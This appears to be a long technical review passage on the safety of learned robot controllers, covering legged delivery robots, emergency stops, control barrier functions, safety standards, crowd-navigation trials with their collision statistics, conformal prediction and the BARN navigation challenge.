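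People stepped in for three kinds of reason:

- Children were in the robot's path. The researchers thought the robot would probably have avoided them, as it did adults, but stopped it as a precaution.
- Tall grass had grown over a trail since the scan. The robot stopped in front of it, and an operator triggered a new route.
- The robot lost track of its position in places such as long corridors, where one stretch looks like the next to a laser scanner. Its waypoints then became wrong and could have been dangerous.

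The third failure was similar to the suspected fault on Astrobee but had milder effects. The navigation policy avoids obstacles using a terrain map built around the robot, so it doesn't need the robot's position in the city to do this. The robot kept avoiding obstacles but couldn't reach its goal until it had found its position again.

The paper describes these interventions but doesn't count them, so it gives no intervention rate. The missions are also too short to show that falls are rare. Even if the robot never fell in the 8.3 km, the true rate could be as high as one fall every 2.8 km, at 95% confidence.

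The paper also compares the learned navigation policy with a conventional planner that used the same locomotion policy. Each method made ten runs in a simulated copy of a real site, where the robot had to find stairs to get past a wall. The planner had collisions, and the learned policy had none. The learned policy computed each decision in 0.34 ms on average, whereas the planner sometimes took more than a second, during which a robot at 2 m/s travels 2 m on an outdated plan. These results are a good argument for learned navigation, although ten collision-free runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The learned policy also got stuck in some runs, after exploring so far that its list of past positions filled up.

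### Safeguards around pedestrians

The terrain map updates too slowly to capture moving people well, so the researchers added a camera that detects people up to 20 m away. The software raises the map height within 50 cm of each detected person, which makes the navigation policy steer around them as it would around a pillar.

Conventional software thus adds the safety margin, but a learned policy still has to keep the robot out of it. The policy receives only the part of the map within 3 m ahead, so a person 15 m away has no effect on it. The edge of the 50 cm margin enters this area when the person is 3.5 m away. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the person is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they will meet in about a second. If the robot reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2 m/s² (illustrative values), it travels 1.4 m before it stops while the person walks 1.9 m, which leaves less than 20 cm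 between them. The robot can also swerve, as it did in the team's tests, but there is little room for a late detection.

The policy was trained on an easier version of this problem, with simulated obstacles approaching at 0.1 to 0.5 m/s, less than a third of that walking speed. The camera also faces forwards. Lee and colleagues chose the speed limits to encourage the robot to face the way it travels, but it sometimes reversed from a blocked path to look for another. It then relied on only the slower terrain map to avoid anyone behind it.

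### From ETH to Austin

Three of the paper's authors also worked for Swiss-Mile, which later became Rivr. The company separated from the ETH laboratory in 2023 and makes stair-climbing delivery robots, according to Nugent (2026) in *Amazon buys ETH robotics spinout Rivr*. Amazon bought it in March 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon acquires last-mile delivery robot startup Rivr* (2026) lists the Rivr Two robot's top speed as 8.7 mph (3.9 m/s) and its payload as more than 60 pounds (27 kg). That speed is nearly twice the ETH navigation policy's limit, so at the same braking rate the robot's braking distance would be almost four times as long.

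*아마존, 네 다리 바퀴 로봇이 오스틴 가정 현관까지 택배 나른다* (송, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed on 7 December 2026 that it was testing a robot based on Rivr's design in Austin, Texas. The robot rides in a delivery van and carries parcels from the kerb to the front door. *Amazon Is Testing Robots That Deliver Packages to Your Door* (Blake, 2026) adds that Amazon's safety staff monitor the robots, customers can opt out, and the company hasn't disclosed the fleet's size. A passer-by posted that a person was steering one robot with a handheld controller and that it needed a second attempt to get over a tree root.

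The trial therefore provides little evidence so far of how safe the robot is on its own. Amazon hasn't published the distance covered or the number of interventions, and the two reports don't specify which parts of the control are learned. If the robot still has the two layers of the ETH design, a human operator replaces only the navigation policy. The operator chooses the speed and direction but can't balance the robot with a joystick, so the locomotion policy still has to keep it upright when the operator orders a stop.

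### The Go2-W runs in Tsukuba

Matsuzawa and colleagues have published a fuller record. They ran their Go2-W at the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual outdoor robot trial in Japan, from 5 to 7 December 2025. The route was about 2.8 km long and included pavements, a park and three staircases, with ordinary pedestrians around. The robot finished all six runs, each in just over an hour.

| | ETH robot, Zurich | Go2-W, Tsukuba |
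|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8.3 km over several missions | Six runs of about 2.8 km |
| Average speed | 1.68 m/s while moving | About 0.7 m/s including stops |
| Avoiding obstacles | Learned policy | Conventional software |
| Standing, rolling and stepping | One learned policy | Three learned policies |
| Interventions | Three kinds, not counted | Two |

The Go2-W's conventional software slows or stops the robot when something blocks its path, and plans a way round if the obstacle stays there. A small learned policy follows the planned path, and three others control the body, one each for flat ground, rough ground and standing still.

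In two runs, an operator had to intervene because of a problem with navigation rather than balance. In one, a road cone blocked the route where the team had deliberately turned off obstacle avoidance, and the operator had to move it. In the other, the robot pulled out around a parked truck at a blind spot, and the operator pressed the emergency stop because a car was coming. The robot could not detect and avoid fast vehicles.

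In the last run, which counts as free of intervention, the robot collided with another team's robot and their wheels became entangled. The motors kept exerting torque until the robot broke free, and their temperature rose sharply. If the wheel had caught somebody's coat, the safe response would have been to release the coat. This run was a success in both completion and interventions, so those measures are not enough to describe safety.

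#### The emergency stop

On a warehouse robot, the emergency stop bypasses the navigation software, but on the Go2-W, the control software reads the button and sets the speed command to zero. The learned policies then bring the robot to rest. This avoids dropping the robot on its belly in front of a car, but it makes the stop depend on the onboard computer, the software and a neural network. In the design the paper describes, pressing the button would have no effect if the computer froze.

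The standing policy was trained for this situation, starting from lying positions and from mid-movement states that a separate locomotion policy generated by following random commands. It learned to bring the robot to a stand with all four wheels on the ground. This is a sensible way to prepare for emergency stops, but the published tests measure speed tracking, slopes and steps. They give no stopping distance or failure rate for an emergency stop, which matters most for safety. The six runs lasted about six and a half hours in total, far too short to support a PL d claim.

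A much simpler fallback would be to lock the legs in a normal standing position. The team tested something close to this in simulation, holding the legs stiff and driving only the wheels. The robot coped with uphill slopes of up to 10° and downward steps of up to 7 cm, but fell on anything steeper. It couldn't climb stairs at all. In the same test, the learned policies handled every slope, up to 20°, and every downward staircase, with steps of up to 25 cm. Locked legs might therefore be an adequate backup on a pavement but not on a staircase, where a fall is most dangerous.

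The choice of policy also depends on the robot's estimated position. The team labelled the stairs on the map by hand, and the robot switches to the rough-ground policy when it reaches them. In tests on the real robot, the flat-ground policy couldn't climb a staircase with 13 cm steps. A position error near the stairs could therefore leave the wrong policy controlling the robot's balance.

#### When a motor protects itself

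The team had hoped to use the manufacturer's controller. The manufacturer doesn't disclose how it works, so it may or may not be learned. In two trial runs in October, the controller shut down after 26 and 36 minutes because a hip motor had overheated. The hips were slowly spreading outwards as the robot rolled, which made their motors work harder and harder.

The researchers changed the rewards and the training terrain until the flat-ground policy made the robot lift its feet about every half second, which brings the hips back into place. In a comparison at about 28 °C, the robot reached 84 °C and shut down after 34 minutes with the manufacturer's controller. With the new policy, its temperature levelled off at around 60 °C and it was still running after 51 minutes. The new policy used more torque overall but spread it over joints that cool more easily.

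Overheating is a safety problem on a legged robot, as well as a reliability problem, because shutting down a motor to protect it removes the force that holds the robot up. A designer could have the robot sit down at, say, 75 °C, before the motor's own protection acts at about 85 °C. This matters most for the rough-ground policy, because it still heats the hips and the robot uses it on stairs.

### Control barrier functions

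So far, the safety of these robots has depended on what their policies happened to learn. A control barrier function is a way to put a mathematical limit on a robot's movement. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They then allow only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The rule lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from danger, but more and more slowly as it approaches the boundary. At h = 0, it can't fall at all. A function counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state, at least one possible action satisfies the rule.

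The simplest case is a robot driving straight at a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall and d_min the smallest distance allowed, so that h = d − d_min. If the robot approaches at speed v, then h falls at the rate v, and the rule becomes

v ≤ α(d − d_min)

With α = 1 per second, d = 2 m and d_min = 0.5 m, the speed limit is 1.5 m/s. At 1 m from the wall it is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. If the robot gets within 0.4 m, it must back away at 0.1 m/s or more. A robot that always drives at the limit reduces h from 1.5 m to 0.55 m after one second and 0.20 m after two, and keeps getting closer to the boundary without crossing it.

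α has to match how hard the robot can brake. To stay at the limit, the robot must slow down at a rate of αv, which is 1.5 m/s² at the start of this example. If α were 2, the limit at the same point would be 3 m/s. A robot that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² needs 3 m to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall at about 1.7 m/s. On a legged robot, the available braking also depends on balance, since a hard stop can tip the robot forwards.

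If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, h falls at v + 1.6, and the speed limit at 2 m becomes 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 m/s, so the robot would already have to be moving backwards. As with the warehouse scanner, the result depends heavily on whether designers assume that people stand still.

### Training with the filter and walking without it

A safety filter based on a control barrier function leaves the policy's action unchanged if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise, like the projection methods for ships, the filter makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the rule. For example, if the policy proposes 2.0 m/s towards the wall and 0.5 m/s to the left, and the limit towards the wall is 1.5 m/s, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed alone.

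Engineers usually run such a filter on the robot, but *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used it only in training. At each step, the simulated robot carried out the filtered action, and the reward included a penalty if the filter had to change the policy's proposal. The penalty has two parts, one for how far the proposal broke the rule and one for how far it was from the corrected action. For the proposal above, these are −0.5 and −0.63. The navigation test multiplied their sum by 100, which would make the penalty −113, while a collision subtracted only 1 point. Training therefore pushed the policy strongly toward actions that needed no correction, well before any collision.

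They compared several versions on a simple simulated task where a disc-shaped robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Success with filter on | Success with filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

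Without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The filter had corrected every unsafe action the policy proposed during training, so those proposals never had bad consequences. Removing the filter hurt performance even more than adding a check after training did in the ship experiments, where the success rate nearly halved. In both cases, the designers changed the conditions in which the policy had learned to act.

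Combining the filter and the penalty fixed most of this, but the penalty seems to account for most of the improvement. Without a filter at run time, the combined version succeeded in 92.7% of layouts and the penalty-only version in 91.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when random disturbances made the robot's movements noisy during training, with the combined version succeeding in 91.7% of layouts and the penalty-only version in 87.6%.

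The team then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid. In one test, an operator commanded the real robot to walk into obstacles, and it slowed down or moved aside. It located the obstacles with a camera and had no filter running. For stairs, the researchers used a different barrier function, based on the distance between the moving foot and the next step, to keep the robot from catching its toes. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on its joint and motion sensors. It climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the barrier method, the robot caught its feet and stumbled. It also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors using the barrier-trained policy.

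These demonstrations are impressive for a robot that can't see the steps in front of it. Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts they made or how many failed, so the hardware tests show that the method can work on a real humanoid but not how reliably it does.

### What is lost with the filter

Yang and colleagues prove a result about the filtered system. After k time steps of length Δt,

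hₖ ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where h₀ is the starting value and the last term is an error that shrinks towards zero as the time steps get shorter. With short steps and a small extra margin, the robot therefore stays safe. The proof is for a simplified robot that moves at exactly the velocity the filter chooses. It doesn't apply to the network that walks the G1, because that network has no filter to correct it.

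With a filter, the safety argument depends on the barrier function, the distance measurement and the robot's ability to follow a speed command. A reviewer can examine each of these, and the argument still holds after the policy is retrained, as it does in a Simplex design. Without the filter, the reviewer has only test results for one network. In the simulated task, removing the filter raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. The operator also loses a warning, because a filter that begins to intervene more often shows that the policy is getting worse before anyone is hurt.

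One reason the paper gives for removing the filter is that humanoids have limited computing power. This reason is weak here, because Yang and colleagues derived a formula for the correction that takes only a few multiplications. Another is that a filter makes a robot overly cautious if the policy was trained without it. Training with the filter solves that problem equally well whether the filter is later removed or kept on.

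Noise is a more serious objection. If the robot misjudges its own movement or the obstacle's position, the filter might make a sudden correction that upsets the robot's balance. Removing the filter doesn't remove the error, though, because the policy uses the same camera to locate obstacles. If the distance can be wrong by 0.2 m, an engineer can add that to d_min, which lowers the speed limit in the example from 1.5 to 1.3 m/s. Training with the filter and penalty and then keeping the filter gave the highest success rate in the table, and it is the better choice for most uses near people.

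Even then, the filter limits the robot's motion but does not keep it upright. If the filter commands zero speed, the learned controller still has to stop the robot without falling. Engineers could also define a barrier function for balance, but it would have to account for the legs, the ground and the forces between them instead of treating the robot as a moving point. Keeping people at a distance is simpler. If a 1.3 m robot always has at least 1.3 m of clear floor around it, plus the distance it might travel while falling, a fall damages the robot but is unlikely to injure anyone. This is practical in a fenced part of a factory but not at a customer's front door.

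### Standards for robots that can fall

Until recently, no ISO safety standard suited legged robots in the workplace. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial sites. An ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes legged robots.

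ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have legs or wheels, with or without arms. The standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it omits robots that an operator steers entirely by hand. A planned second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

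The draft had reached stage 30.20, at which committee members comment on it, by June 2026. Novanta, a component supplier that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in about mid-2028, after a wider round of comments and a vote. DIN lists a European version dating from January 2026. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one each on mechanical and electrical safety.

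ISO says its draft deals with all significant hazards of these robots, which must include falling, but the published scope doesn't prescribe a way to stop. According to Novanta, the committee wants to specify safe outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. A robot could then sit down before losing power, for example, or keep balancing where it stands. Each manufacturer would have to show that its method works, and one that uses a learned balance controller would need much better evidence than the trials above provide.

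For robots outside industry, ISO points to ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots and is being revised to cover service robots more broadly. The 2014 edition treats instability as a hazard and includes stability control among the functions that may need a performance level. In principle, the controller that keeps a service robot upright can therefore count as a safety function, and a learned controller would have to meet the same performance level as any other. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety and found that key safety standards are not being adapted as fast as the technology is developing.

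Delivery robots show where the boundary between the two standards falls. If Amazon used a Rivr robot inside a warehouse closed to the public, ISO 25785-1 would apply once ISO publishes it. The standard does not cover the same robot when it climbs a customer's front steps in Austin, even though a fall there could injure an untrained passer-by who didn't choose to be near it.

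## Robots in crowds: what trials with pedestrians can show

A warehouse robot can stop whenever somebody enters its scanner field, but a robot that did this in a busy station would hardly move. A station robot has to pass close to people untrained in working near robots, and its safety depends partly on where they walk next. Several research groups have used RL to train policies for moving through crowds. In most of their studies, the policy learns among simulated pedestrians, the researchers test it in hundreds of simulated episodes, and a real robot then makes a few runs among real people.

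### From a simulated crowd to an exhibition hall

*Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, published in September 2026, is a typical example. The H2INT policy receives the robot's position, speed and goal, and the relative positions of nearby people. It does not receive people's speeds, which real sensors measure poorly, but it can use its memory to infer how they are moving.

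On an ordinary step, the robot gains 4 points for each metre of progress towards the goal. It gains 10 points for arriving and loses 20 for a collision. If it comes within 0.25 m of someone, a penalty of 10 × (0.25 − d) replaces the progress reward, where d is the gap in metres. At a gap of 5 cm, the penalty is 2 points per step, so ten such steps add up to the penalty for a collision. Every step also deducts 0.025 points to discourage delay.

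The simulated pedestrians follow a standard rule called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance). Each pedestrian chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming the others will do their share to avoid them. The researchers added a probability that a pedestrian responds to the robot when it is in view. A pedestrian who doesn't respond moves as if the robot were not there. Training started with a mostly responsive crowd and gradually made it less responsive.

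The researchers then ran 500 test episodes for each kind of crowd, and compared H2INT with a robot that itself followed the ORCA rule.

| Simulated crowd | H2INT collided | ORCA robot collided |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, 70% likely to respond | 1% | 3% |
| 20 people, 50% likely to respond | 3% | 9% |
| 20 people, 30% likely to respond | 6% | 22% |
| 20 people, none respond | 5% | 30% |
| 30 people, none respond | 12% | 49% |

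H2INT was clearly better than the older rule. But successful runs in the third crowd averaged about 14.5 seconds, so a 6% collision rate means roughly one collision for every four minutes of driving. The crowds were deliberately difficult, and a real robot would also slow down or stop for reasons the simulation leaves out. Still, these figures are not evidence that the policy is safe enough to use without further protection.

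The paper illustrates one real run, a collision-free trip through an exhibition venue in which a lidar-based detector located the people who crossed the robot's path. The researchers say the run confirms the policy's ability to work from real sensor data "rather than statistical superiority". They are right to be cautious, because one collision-free run is compatible with almost any collision rate.

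### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot collides in a fraction p of its runs, and the result of one run has no influence on the next. The chance of n runs in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the collision rate is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n runs with a clean record, the upper limit on the true rate is the rate above which such a record would occur less than one time in 20. For more than about 20 runs, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

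| Runs without a collision | 95% upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that the collision rate is below 1%, a team needs 299 runs if there are no collisions, or 473 if there is one.

Published limits for the same result can differ slightly. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which is an upper limit of 16.8% on the failure rate. That limit comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. The 13.9% limit is one-sided and allows the full 5% for the error that matters for safety, which is underestimating the failure rate.

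Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a team needs about 356 independent trials of each policy to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same statistics apply to robot hands. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) with 20 trials per policy, a policy that scores 18 points higher still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one.

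### When the calculation fails

The formula assumes independent runs, and runs with the same people are seldom independent. Suppose ten volunteers each walk past a robot ten times, and a volunteer who steps aside once usually does so again. The 100 runs then carry about as much information as

100 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of runs per volunteer and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 100 runs are worth about 18, and the upper limit is 15% instead of 3%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of different objects matters more than the number of attempts. For robots in crowds, the equivalent is the number of different people and places.

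The limit also holds only for the conditions tested, so researchers who test in a wide hall at a quiet hour learn little about a narrow corridor when a lecture ends. They could avoid this by listing the places and times in the robot's operating domain and testing at a random sample of them, but the demonstrations in these papers took place at sites the researchers picked.

Retraining a network restarts the count of test runs. Suppose a robot brushes against somebody on its twelfth run, the team retrains the network, and the robot then makes eight runs without contact. Only those eight are evidence about the new network, so the upper limit on its contact rate is 31%. Smaller changes can matter too, and *Physical AI* points out that a different control rate or length of observation history also changes the system under test.

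Reporting only the best of several policies can make a robot look safer than it is. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each of which collides in 15% of runs. Any one of them has only a 4% chance of completing 20 clean runs, but there is a 33% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the team reports only that policy, its 20 clean runs appear to rule out the true collision rate of 15%. The team can avoid this by choosing a policy and then testing it again in new runs.

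A team that checks the results after each run and stops when they are good enough biases its findings. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping without this bias. *Physical AI* describes one that reduces the number of trials by up to 32%.

### Why simulated crowds mislead

Thousands of episodes are easy to run in simulation, so sampling error is rarely the main problem. The larger uncertainty is whether the simulated people behave like real ones. In the H2INT tests, the ORCA robot's collision rate rose from 3% to 22%, with no change to its program, when the average chance that a walker would respond fell from 70% to 30%. A designer who doesn't know how often real people make way for a robot can't tell which figure applies.

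Many studies make the robot invisible to the simulated people so that the policy can't learn to rely on them to give way. In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that policies trained this way adapted well to people who did react, while policies trained among reactive people did not adapt to those who ignored the robot. Invisibility is therefore a cautious choice for training, but it leaves out reactions that increase the risk, such as when a pedestrian and a robot both move to the same side, or a child runs up for a closer look.

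In the trials reported in *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018), people changed direction and slowed down when they expected to collide with a robot. Changes in the robot's speed also affected how they moved. A new policy can therefore change the behaviour of the crowd around the robot, so recordings of people walking near a robot running the old policy may not represent how people will move around the new one.

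*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a small number of real trials with a large number of simulated ones to get a valid confidence interval for a robot's performance. The real trials are used to correct for the simulator's errors. This is harder for a robot in a crowd than for a robot arm, because a researcher can place the same cup in the same position in the simulator and the real trial but can't ensure that real and simulated pedestrians make the same choices.

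### Near misses and comfort

Collisions are so rare in trials with volunteers that most studies record none. Near-miss measures, such as the smallest distance between the robot and the person or the shortest time to collision, are more informative because every run provides a value.

*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) used projected time to collision, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which they approach each other along the line between them. If they are 1 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, the projected time is 0.5 s, even if they are on course to pass each other safely.

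In one trial, a robot drove towards a pedestrian in a hallway and had to get past. The researchers compared two conventional programs with a human operator who steered the robot at a fixed speed. Both programs steer the robot as if nearby people pushed it away. The push depends on distance in one program and on projected time to collision in the other. After each run, the pedestrian rated the encounter from 1 to 5.

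| Control | Closest distance (average) | Shortest projected time (average) | Comfort (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based program | 0.73 m | 0.58 s | 3 |
| Time-based program | 0.99 m | 1.01 s | 4 |
| Operator at 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.71 s | 4 |
| Operator at 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 0.53 s | 4 |

Distance alone is a poor measure of comfort. The operator kept about the same distance at both speeds, but the projected time to collision was much shorter at 2.8 m/s. Time to collision doesn't fully explain comfort either. The time-based program left more time than the operator did at the slower speed, but walkers rated the operator as somewhat more comfortable, although the medians were equal. They also rated the operator's driving as smoother, which Jafari and colleagues think is the likely reason.

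The time-based program had no collisions in 160 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate would be 1.9% per run. However, the same 32 walkers took part repeatedly, and the limit is 8.9% if each person counts only once. The appropriate limit probably lies between the two. The volunteers had a favourable attitude to robots, which may have raised the comfort ratings.

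Instructions to participants can also affect the results. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), researchers asked ten participants to walk towards a robot in a corridor about 3.2 m wide and treat it like a bicycle on a pavement. The instruction makes the encounters easier to compare, but people in a shopping centre would not receive it and may behave differently.

None of the four kinds of control in the hallway trials used RL. For comparison, Jafari and colleagues list results from another team's RL policy. The robot using it came within 0.59 m of people on average and spent 33% of its path less than 1.2 m from them, compared with 11% for the time-based program. The comparison is only suggestive because the robots drove at different speeds in separate experiments.

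Better comparisons would require RL studies to report the same measures. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) surveyed more than 100 works on RL and found no standard social metrics and too little evaluation centred on people. The H2INT paper, for example, reports collisions, travel time and changes in speed, but neither clearance nor comfort. Even with good near-miss measurements, researchers could not derive a collision rate without knowing how often near misses turn into collisions. Driverless-car companies can count crashes directly over very large mileages, but crowd robots have not travelled that far.

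### Conformal prediction

A robot can also allow for errors in its predictions. Conformal prediction uses past errors to calculate a region that should contain a pedestrian's next position with a chosen probability.

Suppose a program predicts where people will be in one second. Engineers measure how far each of 99 predictions was from the person's actual position and rank these errors from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions as these 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 m, a circle of radius 0.4 m around the next prediction has a 90% chance of containing the person.

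In general, for n recorded errors and an allowed failure probability α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that conformal prediction works for any predictor and any distribution of errors. A poor predictor produces larger circles around people's predicted positions. The planner then keeps the robot's body clear of the person's body plus the circle.

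The old and new errors must be exchangeable, meaning they could swap places without changing the probabilities. People who react to the robot can break this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car among pedestrians. Engineers measure how people cross in front of a slow car and calculate a small circle. The small circle lets the car drive faster, but people cross differently in front of a faster car, so the circle may no longer be valid. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem when several robots update their safety margins.

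Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by calculating how much a planned policy update could change people's movements and adjusting the circle to allow for it. If the recorded errors give a radius of 0.5 m, and the update could shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 m, the new radius is 0.8 m (illustrative values). The guarantee then still holds after the update, but engineers need to know the maximum amount that people could react to a given change. Huang and colleagues instead simulate how the crowd would respond to each planned movement and recalculate the circles. Their simulated people follow ORCA, so the reliability of the circles depends on how accurately ORCA models human behaviour.

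### SoNIC: adjusting the circle during the run

Yao and colleagues adjust the radius while the robot drives, a method called adaptive conformal inference. After each prediction, the program compares the radius with the actual error:

new radius = old radius − γ(α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, a miss enlarges the radius by 9 cm and a hit shrinks it by 1 cm. The two balance when one prediction in ten misses. SoNIC runs three versions with different values of γ and favours whichever has recently performed best.

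The policy receives the radii along with the predictions. During training, constrained RL limits the robot's total intrusion into the zones around people to an average of about 0.16 m per episode. Yao and colleagues limited intrusions rather than collisions because intrusions are much more frequent and so give the policy more to learn from.

In one study, the robot was tested with 20 simulated people in a 12 × 12 m area. It was also tested with two kinds of crowd that were not used in training. In one, a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2.0 m/s, compared with a maximum of 1.5 m/s in training. In the other, everyone followed a different movement rule, the social force model.

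| Policy | Training crowd | Some people rushing | Different movement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL without error estimates | 7.3% | 25.8% | 4.3% |
| RL that receives the radii | 5.9% | 23.0% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for intrusions | 5.1% | 19.5% | 1.6% |
| SoNIC | 2.9% | 12.8% | 1.0% |

SoNIC had the fewest collisions in every crowd, although it took about 17.5 seconds to reach the goal, compared with 12.9 seconds for RL without error estimates. But its collision rate varied by a factor of 12 between crowds, more than any two policies differed in the same crowd. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, suggests that this variation arises because both the predictor and the policy can overfit to one kind of crowd, and their errors then compound.

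#### Where the guarantee fails

SoNIC's 90% guarantee covers whether people stay inside their circles, not whether the robot hits them. The robot can still enter a circle, because training constrained the policy only on average and no filter checks the robot's actions afterwards.

The 90% also applies to each person separately, so among 20 people, about two will be outside their circles at a typical moment. If the errors were independent, there would be only a 12% chance that all 20 were inside.

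The adaptive guarantee also holds only as a long-run average. The program can meet its target with nine correct predictions in an empty hall and one miss when somebody steps out from behind a pillar. The guarantee doesn't restrict when misses occur, and they are most likely when people do something unexpected.

Finally, the robot can't draw a circle around a person it hasn't detected. Yao and colleagues report that the real robot sometimes failed because it missed people or because its lidar was sensitive to lighting. They show selected runs among sparse and dense groups on an outdoor terrace but don't say how many runs they made or how many failed, so the trials can't be used to put an upper limit on the collision rate.

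#### Counting the exceptions

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, include some of these failures in the guarantee. Their robot uses a conventional planner rather than an RL policy, but a similar check could surround a learned one. Before each movement, the program tests the planned path against a region that covers the combined errors for everyone the robot is tracking. If the path fails, it tries a list of slower or turning movements, and brakes if none of them passes. Guo and colleagues prove that the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to somebody is at most

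δ + r + missed + uncertified

where δ is the chosen error rate, "missed" is the share of steps with an undetected person, and "uncertified" is the share in which no movement, including braking, passed the test. If these are 5%, 2% and 3%, the total is 10% plus r.

The term r allows for the time the method needs to adapt, and it shrinks slowly. If one design constant is set to 1 for illustration, r is about 23% after 1,000 steps and still 11% after a million. A smaller constant reduces r in proportion. The bound is useful mainly for identifying which exceptions engineers should measure. To measure how many people are missed, they need a second, more reliable way of detecting people.

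### The BARN challenge

For the real-world runs in these studies, researchers used their own robots and chose the sites. An open competition avoids both problems. The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge has tested entries on a standard wheeled robot every year since 2022, first in simulation and then on physical courses that the organisers build from cardboard boxes. The courses contain no people, but they test whether a robot can get through gaps with a few centimetres to spare, which it must also be able to do in a crowd.

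After the 2022 round, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2022) concluded that navigating such spaces, though apparently simple, was "far from being a solved problem". The report on the third round, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2024), noted that teams had adopted new machine-learning approaches. Learned systems then disappeared from the physical finals, where every finalist in 2025 and 2026 used classical methods (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, 2026).

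Four teams competed in the June 2026 finals in Vienna. On each of three courses, each team had one "cold" trial without any tuning and then up to five timed trials. Only the best three results per course counted towards the official score.

| Team | Simulation score (maximum 0.5) | Official physical score | Successes in all 18 trial slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 0.4975 | 7 of 9 | 7 |
| EW-Glab | 0.4880 | 5 of 9 | 7 |
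| Team Robo | 0.4515 | 3 of 9 | 3 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0.4814 | 0 of 9 | 0 |

The simulation scores were a poor guide to the physical results. UFAM + INDT's simulation score was 97% of the winner's, but the team never finished a physical course. Only one of the 12 cold trials succeeded, so nearly all the successes came after teams had seen their robot fail and adjusted it. EW-Glab completed as many trials as the winner, but the official scores don't reflect this because five of its successes were on one course, where only three could count. Wireless interference also cut the team off from its robot for most of its session on another course.

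Xiao and colleagues argue that classical systems suit these courses because engineers can inspect them, find faults and tune them quickly. These qualities also help with safety assurance. But no team entered a learned system in the last two finals, so we cannot judge from the results how a good RL policy would have done. Two learned systems that the organisers supplied as examples ranked above the classical examples in simulation, though seven teams scored higher than either.

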